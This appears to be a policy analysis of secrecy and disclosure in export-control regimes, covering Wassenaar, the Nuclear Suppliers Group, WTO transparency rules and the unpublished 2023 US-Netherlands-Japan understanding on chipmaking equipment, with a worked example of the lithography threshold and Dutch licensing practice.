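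An understanding among three governments to withhold chipmaking equipment from one of its largest buyers affects trade policy in any ordinary sense. The mention of agencies also suggests that an arrangement between ministries could count. But lawyers normally use "in force" for binding agreements, so an informal understanding might be excluded for the same reason that it falls outside Article 102.

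Western governments have relied on this provision themselves. In 1982 the EEC, nearly all of whose members belonged to CoCom, wanted Hungary to publish the product lists attached to its trade agreements with other communist countries. Hungary refused, saying that publishing the lists would damage its companies' bargaining position. Article X lets governments withhold confidential information if revealing it would harm law enforcement, the public interest or the legitimate commercial interests of particular firms.

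Governments that want to keep an agreement secret can also rely on Article XXI(a) of the GATT, which the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019) reproduces. Under it, no member has to furnish information whose disclosure it considers contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (b), which covers actions such as embargoes, applies only in listed circumstances, such as trade in nuclear materials or arms and times of war, and in 2019 a WTO panel held that it could review whether those circumstances existed. Paragraph (a) has no such list, so a government may find it easier to justify hiding an embargo agreement than to justify the embargo.

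Panels have not settled how these provisions fit together, partly because they rarely need to. In 1988 a panel reported on an EEC complaint that Japan's monitoring of semiconductor export prices lacked transparency. The panel found the export measures unlawful on other grounds and declined to rule on the transparency claim, because Japan would have to remove or change the measures and publishing them would not make them lawful.

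### Challenging an agreement that nobody will confirm

In 1949 Czechoslovakia, working with limited information, complained under the GATT that American export licensing discriminated against it. According to the WTO's *Article XXI*, a summary of the dispute, it built its case from what Americans had said in public: a statute, a Commerce Department schedule, a speech at the United Nations and an official's testimony to Congress.

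According to the GATT's *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949), the Czechoslovak delegate, Augenthaler, said the United States had stretched the term "war material" so far that "no one knew what it really covered". The American delegate answered that export controls affected only 200 of 3,000 groups of goods. The members rejected Czechoslovakia's complaint by 17 votes to 1, with three abstentions. Pakistan's delegate said he voted against it because Czechoslovakia had not proved the charge.

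Politics probably decided most of the votes, and Britain's delegate said that every country must have the last word on its own security. But Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which all voted against Czechoslovakia, had met in Paris five months earlier to discuss their own controls on trade with the East, and nobody mentioned that meeting in the debate.

China faced a similar problem in 2023. At the WTO's Council for Trade in Goods on 3 and 4 April, it put the "agreement between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands" on chip exports on the agenda, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *US and China Clash over National Security Exception at Goods Council Meeting*. Its representative asked, "Does the agreement exist?", Ip reported in *China seeks WTO review of chip export restrictions led by US*. If it did, China wanted the three governments to notify the WTO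 of it so that other members could review it. The Jakarta Post's *China urges WTO to sift US-led chip export curbs* (2023) reported Chinese state television's claim that the three countries had violated the WTO's principles of fairness and transparency.

None of the replies answered the question. *China strongly criticizes US over its use of national security measures* (Kanth, 2023) reports that the United States called the council the wrong place to discuss national security. Japan said that its export controls followed its own foreign exchange and trade law and were consistent with WTO agreements. The European Union said the Dutch measure was a national control allowed by EU law. *China Insists US, Japan, Netherlands Clarify* (Feng, 2023) reports that China's representative suggested the three governments were keeping quiet because they might know that the deal broke WTO rules. Keeping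 an agreement secret invites this kind of accusation and makes it hard to rebut.

An embargoed country naturally wants to read the terms of the embargo, so China's demand is no evidence that publication would have served the three governments. But it does show how much secrecy limits a legal challenge. China could only ask whether the 2023 understanding existed. When it brought a formal WTO case against the American chip controls in December 2022, those controls were public, so it could name the measures and the articles it thought they broke. That case, which includes claims under Article X, is still pending, according to *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

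Once the Dutch and Japanese rules were public, China could challenge them too. At a later council meeting in 2023, it asked why the three countries had introduced controls on the same industry within such a short time, as the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *WTO Council for Trade in Goods Meeting* reported. It got much the same replies.

Dutch and Japanese citizens could learn little more about the terms than the Chinese delegation could. CSIS's *Japan and the Netherlands Announce Plans for New Export Controls* reports that neither government named China as the target or mentioned an agreement with the United States when it announced the new controls in March 2023, probably in the hope of avoiding retaliation. A Dutch voter could read the rule when it came out, but could not find out whether the government had promised Washington to keep it, or to tighten it whenever the Americans tightened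 theirs.

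## The case for publishing the list and keeping the rest confidential

The arguments for secrecy and for publication mostly concern different parts of an agreement. Giving exporters fair notice requires publishing the control list, but not revealing which delegate objected to a sale or how an intelligence service discovered that a trading company was buying for an army. Governments lose little by publishing the list, because their national rules already reveal most of it, but publishing their objections to a sale could offend a customer or expose an informant.

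Governments can therefore publish the rules firms must obey and keep their deliberations, refusals and intelligence confidential. This does not help a government that fears any mention of its participation, as France did in 1951. Wassenaar reduces that fear because, under its founding text, the arrangement has no target state, so a member can admit to taking part without admitting to an embargo. To get this wording, the members had to leave the hardest question, whom to deny, to each government.

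### Wassenaar's rules

CoCom ended on 31 March 1994, and its members kept applying its lists at home while they negotiated a successor. In September 1995 they welcomed Russia, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia into the talks, so the new arrangement took in the main country that CoCom had existed to deny. The first plenary, in April 1996, broke off because the members could not agree. In July, 33 founding members approved the *Initial Elements*. The Wassenaar Arrangement's rules, as later amended, work like this:

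1. The members agree on a munitions list and a dual-use list. Every decision needs consensus. The dual-use list has two annexes, for sensitive and very sensitive items.
2. The arrangement publishes the lists. The 2025 plenary ended on 4 December, and the new lists came out the next day with a summary of the changes, according to ESU's *Chaudfontaine Newsletter* (2025).
3. Each member controls the listed items under its own law and has "sole responsibility" for every decision to sell or refuse. Russia and Ukraine added a footnote that they view the dual-use list as a reference list. The footnote also covered France until 2009.
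4. The members tell each other which sales they have refused and, for the sensitive items, what they have approved.
5. They keep all this confidential, including their discussions and any use they make of the information.

In step 4, members report refusals for ordinary dual-use items as totals, twice a year. For sensitive and very sensitive items, they report each refusal within 60 days, and preferably within 30, with the buyer's name and address, any agents, the stated use and the reason for refusing.

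Suppose Germany refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a trading company in a country outside the arrangement. The other members learn the company's name within 60 days. If the company then tries Italy, Italian officials can see that Germany turned it down. They may still approve the sale, but if it is essentially identical to the one Germany refused and they approve it within three years of that refusal, they have to tell every member within 60 days. If the laser were on the ordinary list, Italy would have seen only a half-yearly total and would probably never have connected it with this buyer.

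There are good reasons to keep the notices private. A notice may name a company that has done nothing wrong. Publishing it would also reveal to a smuggling network which of its fronts officials had spotted, and a supplier outside the arrangement could use a file of refused sales to find customers. The members' wider exchanges are even more sensitive, since they can cover procurement networks and the technologies that a country's weapons projects still lack.

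This confidentiality makes compliance harder for honest exporters, because some items that are not on the published list also need a licence. According to the Official Journal of the EU (2026), Hungary and Luxembourg require a licence for an unlisted dual-use item if the exporter has grounds to suspect that the buyer intends it for certain prohibited uses, such as chemical or nuclear weapons. The exporter must judge this without seeing the notices in which governments have already named suspicious buyers. A government can warn a single firm with an "is informed" letter, which gives the government's conclusion but not its evidence. That is probably the best compromise available, but it helps only if officials know about the sale in time.

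### Reading a published threshold

Wassenaar's entry for lithography machines shows what publication gives a reader. An exporter can settle the wavelength test by looking at the machine's specification. The other test, for machines that can print features of 45 nanometres or less, sounds like a measurement, but it is a calculation. A technical note in the list gives the formula:

minimum resolvable feature size = (wavelength × K) / numerical aperture

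The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and the note sets K at 0.35. CSIS's paper on the 2023 understanding ranks five types of lithography machine from most to least advanced. With typical figures for a good machine of each type, the formula gives these results:

| Type of machine | Wavelength (nm) | Numerical aperture | Feature size by the formula (nm) | Covered by the entry? |
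|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) | 13.5 | 0.33 | 14 | Yes |
| Argon fluoride immersion | 193 | 1.35 | 50 | No |
| Argon fluoride dry | 193 | 0.93 | 73 | No |
| Krypton fluoride | 248 | 0.93 | 93 | No |
| I-line | 365 | 0.65 | 197 | No |

The immersion machine, which focuses light through a film of water, misses the threshold by about 5 nanometres. It would need a numerical aperture of about 1.5 to meet it, but water-based lenses reach only about 1.35. The entry therefore covers EUV machines but nothing less advanced.

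The formula describes a single exposure, but chipmakers can expose the same layer several times, printing part of a dense pattern and then the rest in the gaps. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, used this technique, called multiple patterning, with immersion machines to produce its first 7-nanometre generation of chips in 2018. The threshold is therefore based on what the machine does in one pass, while governments worry about what a factory can make with it. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively deny sales of both EUV and immersion machines to China, according to CSIS.

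The constant K matters as much as the threshold. For a single exposure, K cannot go below 0.25. If the note used that value, the immersion machine would come out at 36 nanometres and would need a licence. If a government published the 45-nanometre figure but kept the note confidential, its exporters could not tell which machines needed a licence, so the published list has to include the technical notes. Publication also lets outsiders check the members' work, but anyone with a calculator, including Chinese buyers, can find the immersion gap.

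Even a complete list entry shows only when a firm must apply for a licence. The Dutch government stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019, although the Wassenaar Arrangement did not require it to.

### Why governments share evidence with some bodies

*Secrets in Global Governance* (2020), by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, supports the confidential half of the arrangement with its theory of a disclosure dilemma. A government often has evidence that another state is breaking a rule and wants others to act on it, but showing the evidence may reveal how the government collects intelligence and cause it to lose the source. In trade disputes, the evidence may be a company's costs, which competitors would want to see. The government may then keep quiet or make an accusation that nobody can check. An international body can solve this problem if it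 can receive the evidence, act on it and stop it from spreading.

Their main test is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. They found that after the agency strengthened its protection of intelligence, governments shared more with it, and there were fewer suspected nuclear facilities. The agency made these changes in the 1990s, just after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear programme and the Cold War had ended, so other causes may explain part of the result. Carnegie and Carson also point out a cost: governments with good intelligence gain quiet influence, because they choose what to show. (They have separately argued that publicising violations can backfire.)

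Wassenaar fits the theory only partly. The IAEA's staff can weigh evidence and send inspectors, while Wassenaar has a small secretariat and its notices go straight to the members. The confidentiality rule keeps the notices from the public but not from Russia, which is a member. The notices also cover only refused sales to countries outside the arrangement, so a member that refuses to sell a sensitive laser to a Russian firm has no duty to report it. Since 2022, such refusals must be among those that Western governments most want to compare.

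If Carnegie and Carson are right, members that distrust Russia should now be sharing less information through the Wassenaar Arrangement. The public cannot tell whether they are. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports that members "continued to exchange information" on transfers and risks, but gives no figures.

### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

The governments that founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group negotiated in private and published the result. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven suppliers, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 without announcing it. They agreed on common guidelines in January 1976. The group had grown to 15 members when it settled the final text in September 1977. In January 1978 the members sent the guidelines to the IAEA, which published them in February as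 INFCIRC/254.

Publishing the guidelines made sense because buyers needed to know the conditions they had to accept. A country that wanted a reactor, for example, had to accept inspections. Publication also let suppliers outside the group adopt the same text. The Zangger Committee, a related group of nuclear suppliers, still publishes its list in the same IAEA series, most recently in November 2025, according to ESU.

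The Nuclear Suppliers Group also published the dual-use list it added in 1992, but it keeps its refusal notices confidential. Its rule on undercutting is stricter than Wassenaar's, because a member is supposed to consult the government that refused a sale before approving the same sale, while a Wassenaar member only has to report the approval afterwards.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is fairly good evidence that a published list and confidential notices can coexist for decades, even when rivals are members. But Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, and neither was the group's target. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in a similar position, but since 2022 Russia, which is still a member, has been the country to which many other members most want to deny technology.

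### Russia's veto

Because changes to the list require consensus, one member can block them. The explanatory memorandum in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributes the small number of changes the export control groups made in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary *Dual-use and arms trade controls* says a Russian veto prevented the Wassenaar Arrangement from agreeing on several additions.

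The freeze is partial, and Russia evidently lets some changes through. In 2025 the members revised entries on lasers, imaging sensors and ceramic composites, and removed certain temperature sensors that they judged to have no military significance.

It can also keep new members out. The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025) quotes a document in which the Montenegrin government says Russia has been obstructing admissions "for some time", although Montenegro has met the conditions.

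In January 2024, American and European officials discussed whether to exclude Russia from the Wassenaar Arrangement or carry on without it, an idea that WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) calls "Wassenaar minus one". The founding text has no procedure for expelling a member, and since every decision needs consensus, Russia could presumably block its own expulsion.

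Russia's blocking of proposals is a serious objection to Wassenaar, but mostly to its consensus rule. A secret list that needed unanimity would freeze just as easily if one member turned hostile. CoCom avoided that problem because it never admitted the Soviet Union. But confidentiality does make the blocking harder to judge. Outsiders can't read the rejected proposals or Russia's reasons, so they depend on complaints from the other members.

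### National lists outside Wassenaar

The willing members have responded by adding the blocked items to their own lists. The 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools was an early way around the block, and it produced no published joint text. Since then, governments have published more, at least about the items.

Controls on quantum computers are a clear case of published limits with unpublished reasons. In 2023 and 2024 Spain, France, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada each published controls on quantum computers with 34 or more qubits (the basic units of quantum information) and error rates below certain limits. The numbers matched, so the governments had evidently agreed on them. New Scientist reported in July 2024 that officials would not explain the scientific basis for them. A firm can obey a threshold without knowing the reasons for it, but it will struggle to argue that the threshold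 is set wrongly.

The United States joined in September 2024, when the Commerce Department added controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some other items, and created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. American firms can ship these items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls, and the department publishes a table of which countries qualify for which items. Anyone can therefore see which countries are cooperating on each item, and governments have a reason to seek a place in the table. In December 2024 the department also adopted an extraterritorial control on some foreign-made chipmaking equipment, with a published list of exempt countries that included the Netherlands and Japan.

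The EU took longer because its law lets the Commission amend the common list only to match commitments that member states have accepted in treaties or as members of the export control groups. The Commission's September 2024 update followed those groups' 2023 decisions, according to its *2024 Update of the EU Control List of Dual-Use Items* (2024). Russia's veto therefore threatened to freeze the EU's list as well.

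The member states worked around this. On 23 May 2025 they told the European Commission that they had all accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission took the view that its powers cover commitments that states make as Wassenaar members, even if Wassenaar has not put them on its list. This is a generous reading of the law, since Wassenaar as a body had not agreed to these commitments. The new list took effect on 15 November 2025.

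The EU did the same again in 2026. The September update that The Brussels Times reported combined Wassenaar's 2025 decisions with additional commitments by the member states, and it took effect on 20 November, according to *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from the software company AEB. New controls on equipment for EUV lithography and single-wafer cleaning appear under 3B501, separate from the Wassenaar entry, 3B001.

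A reader can therefore compare the two lists and work out roughly which proposals Russia blocked, much as readers in the 1970s worked out CoCom's list by subtraction. The commitments are harder to find. The Commission's memorandum gives the date the member states reported them, but it contains no joint text and no information on whether governments outside the EU made the same promises.

Britain reveals even less about where its controls come from. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Notice to exporters 2026/24* (2026) traces some planned changes to the 2025 reviews by Wassenaar and similar groups. It attributes others, on chipmaking equipment, advanced computing and specialised materials, to Britain's "wider international commitments", which it does not name. The regulations went to Parliament on 3 November and were due to take effect on 1 December, according to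 the updated version in Mr. Sanctions' *Notice to Exporters 2026/24* (2026). A British exporter can read every item on the list but can't find out to whom Britain made these commitments or what would release it from them.

Separate national lists can also diverge. EU states may keep their own lists alongside the common one. To bring these lists closer together, the Commission publishes a compilation of them, most recently in July 2026, and any member state may then require licences for items on another's list (Global Sanctions, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*, 2026).

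The Declaration of London of 1909 shows the risk of lists that each government can extend alone. It sorted goods into three public lists: those a navy could always seize in wartime, those it could sometimes seize, and those it had to leave alone. According to Evans (2014), in *Revising export control lists*, it failed mainly because governments could move goods to a stricter list on their own, and during the First World War nearly all trade became contraband. Separate lists would prevent Russia from blocking an addition that every other member wants, as it can under consensus, but they would also let any government make additions that no other government wants. The Commission's answer is "uniform public controls" in all 27 EU member states, but no published text holds the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan to the same wording.

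## The unpublished 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan have never published any joint wording for their January 2023 understanding on chipmaking tools. Outsiders know about it from officials who spoke to reporters anonymously and from the rules the Dutch and Japanese governments later wrote for their own firms.

### What Washington wanted

The American controls of 7 October 2022 were meant to stop Chinese-owned factories from making advanced chips, which CSIS lists as logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, short-term memory at 18 nanometres or below, and long-term memory with 128 layers or more. Sellers needed a licence to send the 11 most advanced types of equipment to any factory in China, but needed one for ordinary equipment only if the factory made chips at those levels. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, could therefore still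 buy ordinary American tools for its 28-nanometre plants, but not for the plants that had reached 14 nanometres.

Washington acted before its allies had agreed, partly to move fast and partly to show that it would accept the same costs it was asking them to bear. This left Dutch and Japanese firms free to take over the sales that American firms gave up, until their governments promised to stop them. The Dutch and Japanese similarly feared that foreign competitors would replace them if they left the Chinese market, according to *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology* (Swanson 2023).

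On 23 November 2022 a Dutch parliamentary committee requested a letter on chip exports, confidential if necessary, to prepare for closed briefings on 1 and 8 December. The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, replied with a public letter and a confidential annex that only members could read. In the public letter, the Dutch government's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), she confirmed that the Netherlands was discussing export controls with the United States, Japan, South Korea and others, but would not describe their positions because the talks were confidential.

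She also said the cabinet judged chip exports by three goals, which were to prevent undesirable uses such as military ones, to avoid unwanted strategic dependence, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership and Western standards. The cabinet had adopted these goals in December 2020 and told parliament about them in confidence the same day.

### An agreement without an announcement

The talks ended in Washington on 27 January 2023. Bloomberg's *Biden Wins Deal With Netherlands, Japan on China Chip Export Limit* (2023) reported the result that day, citing people familiar with the talks. They said the governments planned no public announcement and might need months to finish the legal arrangements. Under the reported deal, the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling China at least some immersion machines, and Japan would put similar limits on Nikon. Earlier that day Mark Rutte, the Dutch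 prime minister, had said that if anything came of the talks, it was "questionable if this will be made very visible".

The following Tuesday Don Graves, the American deputy commerce secretary, acknowledged the deal. "We can't talk about the deal right now," he said, and suggested that reporters ask "our friends in Japan and the Netherlands", according to Silicon UK's *US Official Confirms Japan, Netherlands Joined US China Chip Sanctions*. The Dutch trade ministry had already declined to comment.

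Some officials preferred the word "understanding" because the governments still had details to settle. Swanson reported that the negotiations would probably continue, and that governments had faced questions about whether they could legally impose such restrictions. So in January the three governments had probably agreed on their aims and on some of the machines, but not on a finished list.

None of the governments explained its silence in any detail, though Rutte called the subject sensitive. The usual explanation, fear of Chinese retaliation, comes from CSIS, which noted that China had punished other countries with trade restrictions before. The allies seem to have wanted secrecy more than Washington did. CSIS thought the White House would have loved a signing ceremony but kept quiet because it took its allies' wishes seriously.

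Chinese officials could read about the agreement in the press on the day the talks ended, so official silence only spared Dutch and Japanese ministers from having to confirm it. The ministers presumably hoped China would punish an unconfirmed agreement less severely than a signed one.

It is hard to tell whether keeping the understanding unpublished protected the Netherlands and Japan from Chinese retaliation. When the two governments announced new controls in March 2023, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson threatened both with retaliation. China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, said that "China won't just swallow this", according to CSIS. But the measures China had taken by that spring, such as a cybersecurity review of the American memory-chip maker Micron, fell on American firms. Secrecy may have protected the allies, but China had good reason to choose American targets anyway,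 because Washington had led the campaign and published its own controls. Any protection was brief. That July, days after the Dutch published their rules, China announced controls on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in making chips, and many observers took them as retaliation against all three countries.

### The legal route in The Hague

The EU's common control list mostly follows Wassenaar's, and Russia could veto additions to the Wassenaar list, so the Dutch government needed another legal basis. ASML thought parliament would have to pass a new law. That would have meant an open debate, and the governing coalition had only a thin majority.

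EU law offered two ways to avoid this. Under Article 4 of the dual-use regulation, a government can require a licence for an unlisted item that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that deliver them. It can do this by writing to a single exporter, and it doesn't have to notify the European Commission. CSIS expected the Dutch to use Article 4, and thought Washington kept stressing the link between advanced chips and China's nuclear weapons partly to remind the Dutch of this option.

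Article 4 also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo. The EU has had an arms embargo on China since 1989, but the Dutch foreign ministry told the current-affairs programme Nieuwsuur (2025) that this embargo is only a political declaration and does not meet the regulation's definition.

Under Article 9, a government can put unlisted items on a national list for reasons of public security or human rights, but it has to notify the Commission. The Dutch chose this route. A decree already let their trade minister impose such controls by ministerial order, so parliament did not have to vote.

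By using Article 9 instead of Article 4, the government gave up the option of a secret list but could still avoid naming its target. Only a few Dutch companies make these tools, so under Article 4 the ministry could have written to each of them and published nothing. But it would have had to tie the controls to weapons of mass destruction. Article 9 allows controls on the much broader ground of "public security", which a minister can invoke without accusing any particular country.

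### The rules that carried out the understanding

Schreinemacher's *Letter to parliament on additional export control measures* (2023) announced the plan on 8 March. WorldECR's *Dutch confirm additional semiconductor export controls* (2023) quotes her calling the measures "national". The letter did not mention China (Taipei Times, 2023) and gave the most advanced immersion lithography and deposition equipment as examples. ASML took this to mean it would need licences for its best immersion machines, according to TechNode's *ASML responds to Dutch export controls on semiconductor technology to China* (2023). Schreinemacher also repeated the three goals from December. CSIS took them for a new framework, but the cabinet had been using them for more than two years.

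The Dutch government published the order on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September, seven months after the talks ended. Schreinemacher said it was good for the affected companies "to know what they can expect", according to the government's *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023).

The order appears in the government gazette, the Staatscourant's *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023). It has six entries for equipment:

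- Pellicles for EUV lithography, which are thin films that keep dust off the mask
- Machines that make those pellicles
- Certain lithography machines
- Three kinds of tool that deposit or grow thin layers of material on the wafer

It also covers related software and technology.

The lithography entry covers machines that Wassenaar's formula misses. The Dutch kept the 45-nanometre limit but changed the constant K from 0.35 to 0.25, which lowers the calculated resolution of a good immersion machine to about 36 nanometres. The best dry machines come out at about 52 nanometres, so exporters still don't need a licence for them.

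The order added a second test, for overlay, which measures how accurately a machine lines up a new pattern with one it has already printed. A machine needed a licence only if its overlay error was 1.50 nanometres or less. Overlay matters to factories that expose a layer several times. Together the two tests covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines, but not the older 1970i and 1980i.

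The ministry justified the order by citing the risk that advanced chips would end up in weapons. It named no country and mentioned no agreement with Washington or Tokyo.

Japan announced its own controls in March 2023, and they took effect in July. They cover 23 types of equipment, including etching, cleaning and photomask-inspection tools, and lithography machines at the argon fluoride level or better. Japan applied them to every destination to avoid singling out China. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, told reporters that Japan did not have one particular country in mind.

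The two lists mostly reflect what each country's firms make. Outsiders cannot tell whether the three governments agreed on every entry or agreed only on a goal and left each ministry to write its own list. A later Dutch government paper listed the American controls of October 2022, Japan's of 2023 and China's controls on gallium and germanium as examples of measures by individual countries. That list gives readers no reason to think that the Netherlands had an understanding with the United States and Japan.

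### Why the licensing policy can stay unpublished

The Dutch order requires a licence but sets no criteria for granting one. The minister can attach conditions to a licence and can withdraw it for reasons of foreign or security policy. The government could refuse every Chinese application without amending the order.

Dutch ministers have consistently said that they judge each licence application case by case. Schreinemacher wrote this in December 2022, and her successor Sjoerdsma (2026) repeated it to parliament in June 2026, adding that Dutch policy is neutral between countries and that export control is not an export ban. But the government had stopped granting licences for EUV scanners to China in 2019. Ministers can judge case by case and still refuse every application, so an exporter learns very little from the phrase.

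Licensing statistics could show how officials apply the policy, but the ministry has not released enough of them for outsiders to calculate a refusal rate. It told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China, including Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, in the five years to October 2025, but would not say how many it had refused. The rate would be hard to interpret anyway, because the figure includes Taiwan, a major chip producer and a friendly customer.

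The clearest glimpse of the policy came from ASML, which announced on 1 January 2024 that the government had recently withdrawn part of a licence for its NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, affecting a few Chinese customers (*Statement regarding partial revocation export license*, 2024). Listed companies have to keep their investors informed, so such decisions can become public even when the ministry does not comment on individual cases.

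### Later Dutch changes and the American exemption

In October 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, revised its rules on chipmaking equipment (BIS 2023). The new rules covered some of the older ASML immersion machines that the Dutch order had left out, if they were going to advanced Chinese factories. ASML builds its machines with some American parts, which gave Washington a legal basis for restricting their export.

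The American rule does not apply if the exporting country controls the same machine itself. The Netherlands used this exemption in 2024. Its wider licence requirement took effect on 7 September, according to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024). ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) explains that the company would now apply to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to ship the 1970i and 1980i.

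The Dutch minister, Reinette Klever, said she had acted for security reasons. The change also restored the Dutch government's say over sales by its most important company. China disagreed, and its commerce ministry accused Washington of coercing other countries (van Gerven, 2024, *China condemns Dutch move to copy US export rules*).

The United States used the same bargain more widely with the licence exception of September 2024 and the list of exempt countries that December. An exemption does not prove that a country's controls match the American ones. In testimony to a US House committee, McGuire (2025) complained of significant gaps between American and allied rules and proposed suspending the exemptions until the allies closed the gaps. The MATCH Act would apply similar pressure by law.

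The Dutch went on changing their rules:

- On 1 December 2024 a second national order brought in additional controls on dual-use goods.
- On 1 April 2025 the chip-equipment order began to cover some measuring and inspection tools. Klever called the addition "very limited", according to the Dutch government's *Klever* (2025), and the official text in the Staatscourant (2025) also gave the order a second legal basis, the Strategic Services Act.
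- In November 2025 the government withdrew the second order and replaced the annex of the first, as the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) records. It probably did so because the EU's new common list had taken effect that month.

The published rules give a fairly complete history of what needed a Dutch licence and when, but they do not show which changes the Netherlands had promised Washington and which it would have made anyway.

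### What parliament learned

Dutch MPs have received the rules, usually on the day they were published, and some confidential briefings, but ministers have refused to describe the negotiations. When MPs objected to an American move against ASML's sales, Schreinemacher said that such discussions should stay confidential, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *Dutch politicians angered by U.S. move to block ASML exports to China*. In October 2024 MPs asked which further restrictions the United States wanted, and the Dutch government replied that it could not discuss confidential diplomatic talks. That month Klever (2024) did confirm that the rules also covered parts, software and technology for servicing machines.

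In November the Dutch MP Dassen asked about a report that the US Congress was demanding details of ASML's exports to China, details that the Dutch parliament did not have in full. The government replied in December that ASML would decide for itself how to answer Congress.

In 2026 MPs asked more directly how the MATCH Act fitted with existing bilateral and multilateral agreements on export control with the United States. Sjoerdsma replied on 15 June that the EU regulation was the leading legal framework and that the Netherlands talked to other countries constantly, but that diplomatic confidentiality kept him from going into detail. He didn't mention any understanding from 2023. Eight days later he publicly signed the Pax Silica declaration in Washington while the Netherlands was lobbying against the MATCH Act, as Gore-Langton reported. By November he was telling MPs that the bill went "far,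 far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to China*).

### Sales missing from the export figures

The Dutch government publishes regular figures on the dual-use exports it licenses. In January 2025 Reuters revealed that since September 2023 these figures had left out most of ASML's sales to China, worth billions of euros. EU law requires the government to disclose licences for goods on the EU list, such as EUV machines. The ministry had decided that this duty did not cover the immersion machines on the new national list.

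The Dutch government's November 2024 report to parliament, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2023*, ranked China sixth among destinations for Dutch dual-use goods in 2023, with €253 million. Reuters calculated that China would have ranked first if the figures had included ASML's machines. In the report's foreword, Klever praised the chip-equipment order as a way to monitor more closely who gets the technology.

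The ministry told Reuters that people could easily trace the figures to specific companies, which would reveal sensitive business data. Any Dutch figure for lithography machines is indeed, in effect, a figure for ASML. But the government does disclose licences for EUV machines, which only ASML makes, because EU law requires it. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX criticised the decision, arguing that countries disclose such exports so that others can judge their military capabilities accurately.

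In its report on 2024, the Dutch government acknowledged that its national orders had no reporting duty like the EU's. The same section, on transparency, described the Netherlands as an international leader in the field. Yet in August 2025 the ministry told Nieuwsuur that its published lists contained every licence granted, including those for China. It may have meant only the licences it had a duty to report, or it may have changed its practice without announcing it.

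Nieuwsuur found that a quantum research institute in Shenzhen had received a deep ultraviolet machine from ASML in 2024, and asked the ministry why it had licensed the sale. The ministry would not comment on individual companies. The Dutch order covers immersion machines but not every deep ultraviolet machine, so the public cannot tell whether the government approved this sale or had no say in it.

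### What remained unpublished in December 2026

Neither a joint text nor an official list of what each government promised has appeared. The Dutch and Japanese governments still present their rules as national decisions. Nobody outside the governments knows whether the understanding has an end date, whether a member can leave it, or whether it obliges the allies to follow when Washington tightens its own controls. The last question matters most to ASML, because knowing the answer would help the company predict the next Dutch rule.

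The Dutch ministry has also declined to say how many Chinese applications it has refused, or how often it has sent a firm a one-off order to apply for a licence for goods that are not on any list. It told Nieuwsuur that the number of such orders was commercially confidential.

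## Whether firms comply better when terms are public

Published national rules give firms fair notice of which sales need a licence, even when the agreement behind the rules stays secret. But governments often know things that matter to firms and are in no published rule. Officials agree on a change months before they announce it. They approve a kind of sale that they used to refuse, and tell only the applicant. They write to one company about a restriction and don't write to its competitor. This can affect firms in three ways:

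- Accidental breach: a firm makes a sale that the rules forbid, because it did not know the rule.
- Over-caution: a firm gives up a sale that the rules allow, because it is unsure.
- Unequal treatment: firms that sell similar goods get different information or face different rules.

Strictly speaking, only an accidental breach is a failure to comply. The governments may not mind over-caution, since it keeps more technology from the rival. Unequal treatment could weaken compliance later if firms that keep losing sales to better-informed competitors stop cooperating with officials or lobby for looser controls.

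### American exporters and CoCom in 1989

Most of the evidence from CoCom's time comes from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor. A House subcommittee chairman, Sam Gejdenson, asked GAO how well the government told exporters about changes to the controls. *Advising U.S. Business of Policy Changes* (1990) compared the dates CoCom agreed changes to its industrial list in 1988 and 1989 with the dates those changes appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. GAO staff also interviewed American officials, several exporters, and officials at the British, Dutch, Japanese and West German embassies in Washington.

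The comparison of dates is solid, but the embassy interviews are weaker evidence. A State Department official suggested whom to interview, GAO did not check the answers, and embassies have an incentive to describe their own governments as quick and helpful.

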